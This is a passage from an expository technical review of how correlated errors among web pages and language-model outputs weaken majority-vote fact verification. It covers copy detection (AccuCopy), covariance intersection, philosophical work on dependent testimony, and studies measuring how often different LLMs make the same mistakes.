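m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

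| Correlation r | 2 pages | 5 pages | 10 pages | 100 pages | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

If pages come from similar language models and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, ten of them provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent pages, and a million provide about the same amount. An eleventh page of the same kind would add the equivalent of 0.003 independent pages, while a page with an independent origin, properly weighted, would add 1.

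The correlation in this formula is between errors, which is easy to confuse with agreement between answers. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer five out of six yes/no questions correctly must agree on at least two thirds of them, because both are usually right. Two perfect sources would always agree, even if they were independent. To measure r, you need questions with known answers, so you can see how often the sources are wrong together.

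Some pairs of real pages are more correlated than others, but for a plain average the formula still works if r is the mean correlation over all pairs. Suppose six of ten pages carry the same copied estimate and the other four are independent. Fifteen of the 45 pairs then have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so r is one third and the ten pages count as 2.5 independent ones. If you delete five of the six copies, the remaining pages count as 5, because the plain average no longer gives the copied estimate six times its proper weight. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in their flight data, where voting improved after they kept one site from each group. A version of it also appears in political theory. According to Pivato, Owen argued in 1986 that if voters form correlated groups, it can be better to let each group settle on an answer before the groups vote.

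The effective number has two limitations. It measures scatter, so it misses an error that every page makes on every question. If all the pages overstate city populations by 10%, their average will too, and the variance won't show it. The effective number also reduces dependence to one figure, but sources may be nearly independent on easy questions and almost identical on difficult ones, as the economists are. A verifier using the average correlation would then be too cautious about easy questions and too confident about difficult ones.

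### Double counting in the vote formula

Correlation causes a similar problem for claims that are simply true or false. In Dong and colleagues' example about where Carey works, a source that is 97% accurate contributes a likelihood factor of 162 for the right answer, UC Irvine. AT&T gets a factor of 7.5, and BEA gets 3.3 from a source that is 40% accurate. Suppose other pages repeat the BEA claim, and the program counts each of them as an independent source with 40% accuracy.

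| Pages claiming BEA | Combined factor for BEA | Probability of UC Irvine | Probability of BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 37 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 411 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 169,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Five pages are enough to make the wrong answer the most probable one, and with ten the program calculates that it is almost certain. Better estimates of reliability would not help, because every accuracy in this calculation is already correct. A perfect copy of a source that is right 40% of the time is also right 40% of the time. The program's mistake is multiplying by 3.3 again for a page that would have given BEA as its answer anyway. If the extra pages are all copies, the factor should stay at 3.3 and UC Irvine should keep its probability of 0.92.

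Dependence can also cancel votes that should count. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, describe a film reviewer who always gives the opposite of another reviewer's rating. Averaging the two ratings cancels out the other reviewer's opinion, even though the contrarian has added no view of their own. Contrarians matter less than copies for most factual questions, but Berti-Equille and colleagues expect both in contentious subjects such as politics.

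### When a second report adds weight

Philosophers have argued over the same question in social epistemology, the study of how people should form beliefs from what others tell them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers whether a novice who hears two experts disagree should side with the one more colleagues agree with. He illustrates his doubts with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing from a thousand followers tells the novice no more than hearing from the guru. Rumours are similar if everyone who repeats one has accepted it from someone else.

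Goldman makes the argument precise with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable some evidence is if a hypothesis H is true with how probable it is if H is false. Write X for the first source asserting H and Y for the second source asserting it. The ratio for both reports together is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The first bracket is the evidence from the first report, and the second is what the second report adds. A blind follower repeats the claim with probability 1 whether it is true or false, so the second bracket is 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who repeats only 80% of the guru's claims, regardless of which are true, also adds nothing, because the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

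In 2008, a false report that United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy a second time sent the company's shares tumbling, as Berti-Equille and colleagues recall. Suppose a website publishes a similar story and, based on the site's record, the odds that the story is true are 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. A second website then carries the same story. How much the second report should raise those odds depends on how the second site chooses what to publish.

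| Second website | Chance it carries the story if true | Chance if false | Factor added | Probability story is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republishes everything automatically | 1 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Republishes a random 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 83% |
| Editor checks and catches half of false stories | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 91% |
| Reports independently, right 5 times in 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 5 | 96% |
| Editor checks and catches 90% of false stories | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 98% |

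The careful editor in the last row got the story entirely from the first website, yet adds more weight than the independent reporter. So it is a mistake to discard every page that has a known source. A page adds weight to the extent that its publisher would have left the claim out if it were false. A verifier often cannot observe this, because the automatic site and the careful editor may publish exactly the same words, and the stories that the editor rejected leave no page to find.

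The objections to Goldman centre on followers who check. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that relying on the number of people who hold a view is often a bad idea, but denies the general principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. He argues that Goldman's formal argument for this principle depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady also thinks that this changes how we should treat rumours. It might do so if people tend to drop rumours that conflict with what they know, because a rumour that has passed through many people would then have survived many small tests.

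Jennifer Lackey (2013), whose argument Barnett sets out, goes further and rejects the idea that dependence in itself makes an opinion worthless. Lackey argues that followers add weight if they assess a source, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already believe. Followers who merely repeat the claim add nothing, which Lackey attributes to the irrational way they form beliefs. They would repeat obvious falsehoods, so they aren't the equals of the person they copy, and we don't need a special rule about dependence to explain why we ignore them.

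The two sides disagree less about followers who check than this suggests. Goldman explicitly allows that someone who learns a claim from another person can add real evidence by looking for objections and finding none that hold. In the formula, that person is less likely to assert H when H is false. The same is true of Lackey's careful follower. It is not true of a follower whose checking never changes an answer, and Barnett notes that this follower's agreement provides no evidence to someone who knows that.

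The remaining dispute is over whether several sources can be rational, careful and equally good, yet together count as only one. Barnett's example suggests that they can. Suppose there are two methods for telling the sex of a chicken, one based on its head movements and the other on its strut. Both are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. One person uses the first method and declares a chicken female, while millions use the second and declare it male. An onlooker should consider both answers equally likely, because the millions have in effect run one test. None of them copied anyone, and each is as competent as the lone dissenter, so the example seems decisive against the view that we only need to ignore sources that repeat others. The case closely resembles a million pages that different people produce by asking the same language model the same question, provided the model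 always gives the same answer. If its answers vary, the pages would carry a little more information than one page, but they would still share the model's usual errors.

Barnett therefore defines complete dependence by prediction rather than by cause. An opinion depends completely on one or more others if knowing the others would have let you predict it with certainty. Suppose a student asks three reliable friends for the answer to a logic problem and adopts the majority view. If each friend is independently right 90% of the time, the student is right 97% of the time and is the most reliable of the four. But anyone who has already heard from the three friends learns nothing from the student. Similarly, a website that summarises the majority view of ten other pages adds no information for a verifier that has read those ten. An algorithm that gives each source a single reliability score and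 weights its vote accordingly would still give this website the largest vote.

Checking a source's general record is different from checking its individual claims. Suppose a newspaper examines a news agency's past work, finds it reliable, and then prints all its stories automatically. The newspaper's decision is evidence that the agency is reliable, so it should raise our confidence in the agency's stories. But once we have taken that decision into account, seeing a particular story in the newspaper gives us no further reason to believe it. Barnett makes this point with a student who vets a classmate and decides to copy from her, but is then too ill to sit the exam. His good opinion of her is just as much evidence that her answers are right as it would have been if he had copied them.

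The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to whether another expert holds it, once we hold fixed whether the opinion is true. We could then compare opinions by counting the experts who hold them. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field very often share influences, so independence is a poor default. A verifier that counts every search result as independent evidence in effect follows Pollock's rule. Goldman's reply seems even stronger for web pages than for experts, because publishing a copy takes less effort than becoming an expert. The largest group may still be right, but a smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh it. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

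Neither camp has said much about how large these effects are. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* makes the same criticism of the related debate over how much disagreement should weaken our beliefs, and uses jury theorems to make estimates. The likelihood ratio shows that the probability that matters is the chance that the second source repeats a false claim, but someone still has to measure it.

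### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

Engineers face this problem when several sensors track the same object and share their estimates. An estimate can return through other sensors to the one that produced it and look like new evidence. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a method for combining estimates safely when their correlation is unknown.

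Suppose that two estimates a and b have error variances A and B. If the errors are independent, the best combination has a variance C given by

1/C = 1/A + 1/B.

Each reciprocal measures precision, so this rule adds up the precision of the two estimates. If both came from the same measurement, it counts that measurement twice. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

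1/C = w/A + (1 − w)/B, with w between 0 and 1,

and the combined estimate is C × (w·a/A + (1 − w)·b/B). You can choose w to make C as small as possible. Whatever the correlation between the errors, the true variance of the result is never larger than C, so long as A and B are not themselves too small. The method may be underconfident but is never overconfident.

Covariance intersection works best when the estimates are accurate in different respects. Suppose one report of a ship's position has an error variance of 1 square kilometre from north to south and 9 from east to west, and a second report has the reverse. With w at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, which is a little above the better report's 1 and far below the worse report's 9. If we knew that the errors were independent, we could claim a variance of 0.9, so allowing for unknown correlation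 doubles the stated variance.

The method loses more information when the estimate is a single number, because C is smallest when all the weight goes to the more precise estimate and the other is ignored. With ten equally good pages, it claims no more precision than one page has. This loses little if the pages' errors have a correlation of 0.77, since the ten pages then carry only as much information as 1.26 independent pages. If the correlation is 0.1, they carry as much as 5.3, and the method discards four fifths of the information.

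The same idea applies to votes on claims. A program can average the logarithms of the sources' likelihood factors, with weights that sum to 1, instead of adding them. If ten pages agree on a yes/no question and each is right 80% of the time, each contributes odds of 4 to 1. Adding their votes gives odds of about a million to one, while averaging them gives 4 to 1. Averaging is exactly right if nine of the pages copied the tenth, but it discards nearly all of the evidence if all ten are independent.

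A practical compromise is to average votes within each dependence group, where the pages are likely to share errors, and to add votes across groups. In the Carey example, the five pages that claim BEA would then together contribute a factor of 3.3, and UC Irvine would win with a probability of 0.92. The program would have to place the five pages in the same group, but it would not need an estimate of how strongly they are correlated. If it put each page in its own group, the factor would return to 411.

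## Detecting copying from shared errors, and when detection fails

A program that averages votes within dependence groups must first find the groups, and copied web pages are seldom labeled as copies. The standard method is to look for shared mistakes. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare it to how teachers work out whether pupils copied from each other in a multiple-choice quiz. Two good pupils will give many of the same right answers even if they work independently. But a question has one right answer and several wrong ones, so two pupils who keep choosing the same wrong answers have probably shared their work.

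### How much one shared error proves

Dong and colleagues express this idea as probabilities, using their voting model with its n equally likely false values. Two sources have accuracies A₁ and A₂. A copier takes a share c of its values from the other source and finds the rest independently.

| On a question both answer | If the sources are independent | If source 2 copies from source 1 |
|---|---|---|
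| Same true value | A₁A₂ | cA₁ + (1 − c)A₁A₂ |
| Same false value | F = (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n | c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)F |
| Different values | D = 1 − A₁A₂ − F | (1 − c)D |

Independent sources share a false value only if both err and happen to choose the same one. A copier shares a false value whenever it copies an error, which is far more common. If both sources are right 80% of the time, there are 100 equally likely false values, and a copier copies 80% of its values, then independent sources share a false value on 0.04% of items, while a copier and its original share one on about 16%.

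| On a question both answer | Independent | Copying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
| Different values | 0.360 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

One shared error therefore favours copying by about 400 to 1, while a shared truth favours it by only 1.2 to 1 and a disagreement counts against it by 5 to 1. The ratios multiply because the model treats a source's errors on different questions as unrelated. If one pair of sites in five is dependent, then two sites that share eight truths and one error and disagree once have a 99% probability of being dependent. The probability falls to 4% if they have a second disagreement instead of the shared error.

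Accuracy also helps to show who copied from whom. If a local news site is 95% accurate on stories only it carries and 60% accurate on those it shares with a national site, the local site is probably the copier, because its shared stories differ in quality from its own work.

### Discounting copied votes

A copier may still find some values for itself, so Dong and colleagues reduce its vote instead of deleting it. The program counts the sources behind a value one at a time. It multiplies each source's vote by the probability that the source found the value independently of those already counted:

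I(S) = the product of [1 − c × P(S and S₀ are dependent)] over every source S₀ already counted.

The score of a value is then the sum of w(S) × I(S), where w(S) is the source's ordinary weight.

*Integrating Conflicting Data*, the 2009 paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava that introduced the method, gives an example in which three sources agree on a value. Each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and c is 0.8. The sources count for 1, 0.68 and 0.46 votes, a total of 2.14. Calculating the total from every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08, so the shortcut loses little accuracy. If all three were certainly dependent, they would count for 1, 0.2 and 0.04 votes. Even a million such sources would total no more than 1.25 votes.

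The program's estimates depend on one another. It needs the true values to recognise shared errors, the copying probabilities to count votes, and the votes to find the true values and the sources' accuracies. The AccuCopy algorithm starts with equal accuracies and repeats three steps: estimate the copying between each pair of sources, recalculate the probability of each value with discounted votes, and update each source's accuracy. It stops when the accuracies settle or when it detects that they are oscillating. They sometimes oscillate because a change in the chosen values can reverse the apparent direction of copying, which changes the values again.

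In the example about where five database researchers work, a program that ignores copying scores Source 3, which is much copied, far above Source 1, the only source with every answer right. With copy detection, Source 3 scores 0.53 and Source 1 scores 0.52 after one round. Source 3's wrong answer for Carey still leads, but the correct answer, UC Irvine, overtakes it in the fourth round. By the eleventh, Source 1 scores 0.97 and Source 3 scores 0.40, which is its actual accuracy.

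### The bookstore test

Dong and colleagues tested the method on AbeBooks.com, which lists books from many online shops. They collected 24,364 listings of 1,263 computer science books from 877 stores and tried to identify each book's authors. The stores gave an average of four different author lists per book. For 100 randomly chosen books, the researchers checked the answers by hand against the names on the cover.

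| Method | Share of author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Plain voting | 0.71 |
| Voting with value similarity | 0.74 |
| Source accuracy | 0.79 |
| Copy detection | 0.83 |
| Source accuracy and copy detection (AccuCopy) | 0.87 |
| AccuCopy with value similarity | 0.89 |

Copy detection helped more than accounting for source accuracy, and combining the two helped most. Varying the assumed copying rate between 0.5 and 0.95 made little difference. However, TruthFinder, which does not look for copying, also reached 0.83 when it accounted for similar values, and a gap of 0.02 amounts to only two of the 100 books.

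A larger check supports the ranking but suggests a smaller gain. AccuCopy and plain voting disagreed on 143 books in the whole collection. AccuCopy was right on 119 of them, voting on 15, and neither on the other nine. The net gain is 104 books out of 1,263, or about 8 percentage points, half the 16-point gain in the hand-checked sample.

The program judged that 508 pairs of stores were likely to be dependent. Being copied often evidently did not guarantee that a store was accurate, since the ten most copied stores had an average estimated accuracy of 0.75, and a vote among them alone found the right authors for only 58% of the books.

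The discount improved the answers in the test, but nobody had a list of the real copiers, so the test could not show whether the program had identified them. The most common mistake in the voting results was a missing author. Two shops that each list only a book's first author will give the same wrong answer without any copying, so some of the 508 pairs may have shared only that habit.

Copy detection is also slow, because the program compares sources in pairs. On the bookstore data, it raised the running time from about one second to three minutes. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that it usually makes the process 10 to 100 times slower. That would be a serious problem for anyone scoring the whole web in advance, but would hardly affect a verifier comparing ten search results, which form only 45 pairs.

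### Chains, histories and other correlations

If site B copies site A, and site C copies B, all three share errors. A program that considers each pair separately will report copying between all of them. *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2010) added a step to remove such indirect links. The program picks the links that explain the most overlap, then checks whether the values shared by each remaining pair are still surprising given those links. If C probably copied from B, and B has all fifty values that C shares with A, the program removes the link between C and A. If C and A also share rare values that B lacks, the program keeps the link.

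The new version also uses other evidence of copying, such as unusual formatting, and allows for sites that copy whole records at a time. Dong and colleagues tested it on 18 weather websites, using a reference list of 14 copying links. The 2009 method found six of the 14, and half of the links it reported were wrong. A version that used the extra evidence but didn't remove indirect links found 12 of the 14 but reported 38 in all. The full method found 11 and reported three false links. The reference list was imperfect because Dong and colleagues had inferred nine of its links partly from how much data the sites shared.

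Two of the weather sites' main suppliers were missing from the data. When a supplier is missing, the program can wrongly conclude that one of its customers copied another. A verifier faces the same problem when one language model has written several of its search results, because the model never appears among them.

Update histories can reveal copying that a single snapshot cannot. Berti-Equille and colleagues note that two sites are probably dependent if they make the same rare changes at nearly the same time. Sharing outdated values is weaker evidence, because both sites may simply be slow to update. Li and colleagues describe a later method that jointly estimates how the truth and the pattern of copying change over time, using a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a sequence of observations. Update histories could expose a site that automatically rewrites each story soon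 after a newspaper publishes it. They would help less with pages that different people generate once from the same model and never update.

Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Fusing Data with Correlations*, go beyond copying altogether. They measure how often a set of sources lists the same true facts and how often it lists the same false ones, and treat these as separate quantities. The difference matters. Suppose that each of five sources lists 60% of true facts and 20% of false ones, and that all five list a particular fact. Their agreement can mean very different things:

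| How the five sources overlap | Factor in favour of the fact |
|---|---|
| Independent | 3⁵ = 243 |
| All copies of one source | 3 |
| Same true facts, independent errors | 0.6/0.2⁵ = 1,875 |
| Same errors, true facts found independently | 0.6⁵/0.2 = 0.39 |

In the last row, unanimous agreement is evidence against the claim, because the sources regularly all make the same mistake but are rarely all correct. Copy detection can miss this. It can also wrongly discount the sources in the third row, whose agreement deserves extra weight.

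Pochampally and colleagues give an example in which five programs extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Four of them report the garbled claim that John G. Roberts "administered" Obama, presumably from a sentence about the oath of office. Treating the programs as independent gives a probability of 0.62 that the page states this. But three of the four use similar extraction rules, and allowing for the correlations lowers the probability to 0.37, so their method correctly rejects the claim.

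A full description of n sources requires estimating 2(2ⁿ − 1) quantities, which is 62 for five sources and 2,046 for ten, so Pochampally and colleagues also provide approximations. They estimate the quantities from labelled data. A verifier that retrieves new pages with every search would seldom have labels for those pages, though it might have them for a few well-known language models.

### When errors coincide without copying

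The ratio of 400 to 1 depends on independent errors scattering evenly over 100 false values. Dong and colleagues recognised in 2009 that real errors are uneven, since outdated values and near misses are more common than others. One of their extensions replaces 1/n with the probability that two sources give the same false value when both are wrong. If one popular mistake accounts for 77% of all errors and the rest scatter widely, this probability is about 0.77², or 60%.

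Language models with similar training could plausibly produce errors like this. With the illustrative figure of 60% and accuracies of 0.8, independent sources now share a false value on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.4% of questions, compared with 16.5% under copying. A shared error then favours copying by only about 7 to 1.

The ratio falls further if the sources also tend to be wrong about the same questions. Suppose both are wrong on the same question 12% of the time, instead of the 4% expected by chance. A shared error then favours copying by only 2.4 to 1, and it takes seven of them to provide as much evidence as one did before.

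When the ratio is 7 to 1, the probability of copying drops from 99% to about 60% for the two sites with eight shared truths, one shared error and one disagreement. A program that still assumed 100 equally likely errors would report near certainty that one site had copied the other, even though their owners might just have used the same chatbot.

Dong and colleagues' assumption that errors on different questions are unrelated also becomes doubtful. If a model confuses two scientists with the same surname, it may get the birthplace, employer and publications wrong on every page it writes about either of them. The errors shared by two such pages all follow from one mistake, so they should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

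### When the majority defines the truth

The program can recognise a shared error only if it has a way to tell that the answer is wrong. Suppose ten pages answer the same ten questions. Seven come from one language model and give identical answers, two of which are wrong. The other three pages are independent and answer those two questions correctly, but each makes one mistake of its own elsewhere. The table applies the discounted vote to those two questions, with the original settings (n = 100, c = 0.8 and one pair in five dependent) and equal weights for all pages.

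| What the program takes as true when it estimates copying | Votes for the wrong answer (7 pages) | Votes for the right answer (3 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | 1.25 | 2.90 |
| The majority answers | 2.04 | 1.24 |
| Nothing yet | 1.37 | 2.63 |

If the program starts from the majority answers, it counts the model's two errors as shared truths, each of which favours copying by 1.2 to 1 instead of 400 to 1. It also mistakes the three independent pages' correct answers for two shared errors, so it treats those pages as copies and discounts their votes. The program then selects the wrong answers again and starts the next round from them. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, describes this circularity and confirms it in experiments with language models. The method works if the truth is already known, but fails if the program infers it from a majority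 of dependent pages.

AccuCopy has a partial defence, shown in the last row. In the first round it has not yet chosen any true values, so whenever two sources agree, it allows for the shared value being true or false. Either way, the agreement favours copying by about 1.45 to 1. The seven pages agree on everything, so AccuCopy discounts them heavily, while the three independent pages make different mistakes, which show that they are separate. The right answers win the first round, and later rounds can build on that result.

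But this defence depends on the independent pages making mistakes. If those three were correct on every question, they would agree with each other as completely as the seven do. The wrong answer would then win the first round by 1.37 votes to 1.35, and later rounds would widen the gap.

Dong and colleagues saw a related failure in simulations with ten independent sources and nine copiers of one of them. When sources were wrong 90% of the time, the independent ones seldom agreed, so the copied values kept a slight lead even though the program had detected the copying. That lead raised the copiers' accuracy scores, and their values gradually came to dominate. Adding more independent sources solved the problem.

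They also simulated attacks in which a group of sources tried to make the program accept a false value against 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent. When the group copied all its other data from a leader that was wrong half the time, even 1,000 members could not change one answer. When members copied only half of their data and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when the leader was right about everything else and members copied 80% of its data, but this group would have needed more than 700 members to plant five false values. A language model could quickly write a few mostly accurate websites that differ slightly and share one planted claim, and these would resemble the last group.

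### Too few claims to compare

All these calculations require sources that answer many of the same questions. Only 2,916 of the roughly 385,000 pairs of bookstores, fewer than 1%, had at least ten books in common, even though the stores were all in one trade and described the same kind of product in the same format. The average store listed 28 of the 1,263 books, so two such stores choosing at random would share fewer than one book on average.

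A verifier checking a single claim has even less to compare. Suppose the program in the ten-page example has only one disputed question. One agreement is weak evidence that two pages are dependent, so the discount is small and the wrong answer wins by 3.8 votes to 2.4. Li and colleagues note that sources with only one or two claims are common and hard to score. Judging whether two such sources depend on each other is even harder, because the program can use only the questions that both answer.

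The verifier could collect more claims from the same pages. Two biographies of a scientist might both list a birth date, several employers and some prizes, giving a dozen comparisons. But any competent page will get most of these facts right, so agreement on them is little evidence of copying. The verifier could also keep records for each web domain over many searches. This works for a site that consistently copies from one supplier, but a newspaper that employs reporters and also publishes AI-written summaries may be independent in one section and not in another.

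Li and colleagues point out that copies of a good source are especially hard to detect because they contain few errors. If both sites are 99% accurate, each true value they share raises the odds of copying by a factor of only about 1.008, and a hundred shared true values raise them by a factor of about 2. Failing to detect the copying usually does no harm, since nearly all the copied values are true. But when the original makes a mistake, every copy repeats it, and the mistake gets more weight because the copies are usually accurate.

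### What paraphrase hides

Plagiarism software typically looks for matching strings of words, so a language model that rewrites every sentence can defeat it. The copy detection described here compares values. If a rewritten article keeps the wrong date for a battle, the date still matches the original. Dong and colleagues' 2010 method also counts a reformatted value as copied if it adds no information, such as an author's surname taken from a fuller name.

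Paraphrasing removes some useful evidence. In 2010, Dong and colleagues found that formatting was important for working out which source copied the other, because a copier that keeps the original formats ends up with a mixture of styles. A language model asked to rewrite the material would probably make the style uniform.

A verifier must also extract values from prose before comparing them, and this step can create false evidence of copying. If a verifier uses one language model to read all ten pages, and the model misreads the same ambiguous phrase on two of them, the pages will appear to share an error that neither contains. Even the separate extraction programs in Pochampally and colleagues' Obama example made some of the same mistakes.

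### Discounting without knowing the cause

Copy detection can mistake a common cause for copying, but discounting the sources can still be correct, because the discount formula uses only the probability that two sources are dependent, not the reason. If two pages share an error because one chatbot wrote both, they should still count as little more than one vote, even though the program wrongly labels one a copy of the other. This may also be why the discount improved the bookstore results even if some of the flagged pairs involved no copying.

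Berti-Equille goes a step further and stops using shared errors. If the program knows which model produced each answer, it can divide one vote equally among all the answers from the same model. Otherwise it can count how many other sources agree with a given source more often than some threshold, and give that source a weight of

1 / (1 + number of sources above the threshold).

Neither rule uses the estimated truth, so a majority cannot escape the discount by having its own errors treated as correct. But the result depends on the agreement threshold for grouping pages. In the ten-page example, the seven dependent pages agree with each other on all ten questions, the three independent pages agree with each other on eight, and pages from different groups agree on seven. At a threshold of 90%, the seven dependent pages share one vote and the independent pages get one each, so the right answer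 wins 3 to 1. At 75%, the independent pages also share one vote, and the result is a tie. At 60%, all ten pages share one vote, and the wrong answer wins 0.7 to 0.3.

Knowing which model wrote each page would avoid this problem, but web pages rarely include that information. Without it, the program needs enough overlapping claims to detect which pages agree unusually often. It also needs at least one page outside that group with the right answer, because reducing the group's votes cannot produce an answer that no page gives.

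Correctly discounting copied pages can still make the result worse. Suppose seven pages take their facts from an excellent encyclopedia, and two careless blogs independently agree on a conflicting claim. The seven pages should count as one source with the encyclopedia's high reliability. If the program cannot estimate reliability and gives every independent source an equal vote, the blogs outvote the encyclopedia 2 to 1. As Berti-Equille observes, any rule that discounts a group in agreement loses that group's votes, which lowers accuracy when the group is right. A program that ignores why pages agree will also discount an editor who checked a copied claim and left it unchanged, even though the check adds evidence.

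Labelled questions help with several of these problems. They show which shared answers are errors, whatever the majority believes, and how accurate each group is, so that each group can have one vote weighted by its accuracy. If some pages are known to have separate authors, labelled questions could also show how often independent errors coincide, and so whether a shared error favours copying by 400 to 1, by 7 to 1 or hardly at all.

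## Experiments in which language models are the sources

A shared error is strong evidence of copying only if sources that did not copy each other rarely make the same mistake. Researchers can measure how often language models make the same mistake by giving many models the same questions and checking their answers against a key.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. They used answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. On average, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% for random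 choices, and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, compared with 13% for random choices.

Copy detection depends on this rate. In the earlier example with sources that are 80% accurate, a rate of 60% reduced the odds that one shared error gives in favour of copying from 400 to 1 to about 7 to 1. A rate of 42% reduces them to about 10 to 1. Most of that drop from 400 to 1 comes from the format of the questions, since two models guessing at random among three wrong options would already reduce the odds to 12 to 1.

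Kim and colleagues also estimated how the rate depends on which features two models share. The table gives the increase in percentage points for each shared feature, holding the others constant.

| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

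On Helm, high accuracy matters much more than a shared developer, and two good models from rival companies may be less independent than two mediocre ones from the same company. Part of this effect may arise because accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option or an answer key that wrongly marks the true answer as an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others.

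Counting models from different companies as separate sources can also miss a connection between them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

### Why a correlation of 0.77 measures something else

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question is

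error = probability of "yes" that the model gave − outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training raised the average slightly, to 0.78. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models count as about 1.2.

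This figure is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. Their measure would always be 100% on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, and it leaves out how often two models are wrong together. A complication with Spiro's measure is that the same outcome enters both models' errors. When an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who thought it unlikely has a large error in the same direction, even if they worked independently.

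This effect can be very large. Suppose two people know nothing about the questions, and each writes down a random number between 0 and 1 as a forecast. If half the answers are yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, while the random numbers have a variance of 1/12. The correlation between the two people's errors is then

0.25 / (0.25 + 1/12) = 0.75,

although their forecasts have nothing to do with each other. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore compatible with forecasts that are conditionally independent. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, and human forecasts of these same questions would share the outcomes too.

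The effective number of 1.2 correctly describes how little you gain by averaging the three forecasts, since averaging can't make the events more predictable. But it doesn't imply that three pages by different models would count as little more than one page in a vote on an established fact. All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they share a fault.

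### Newer models

A third measure avoids both complications. Researchers mark each answer right or wrong, then calculate the correlation between two models' marks to see whether they fail on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this for nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested small open models and newer commercial ones on choosing the better of two answers.

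| Study | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 commercial and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three newest models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had erred independently, that rate would have been about 0.02%. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these errors are debatable. But the effective number rose only to 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

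Knowing who made a model is again little help in judging its independence. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Differences in ability seem to matter more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between commercial and small open models. But independent sources help only if they are also accurate enough. Adding five small models to six commercial ones doubled the effective number, yet a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three newest models alone.

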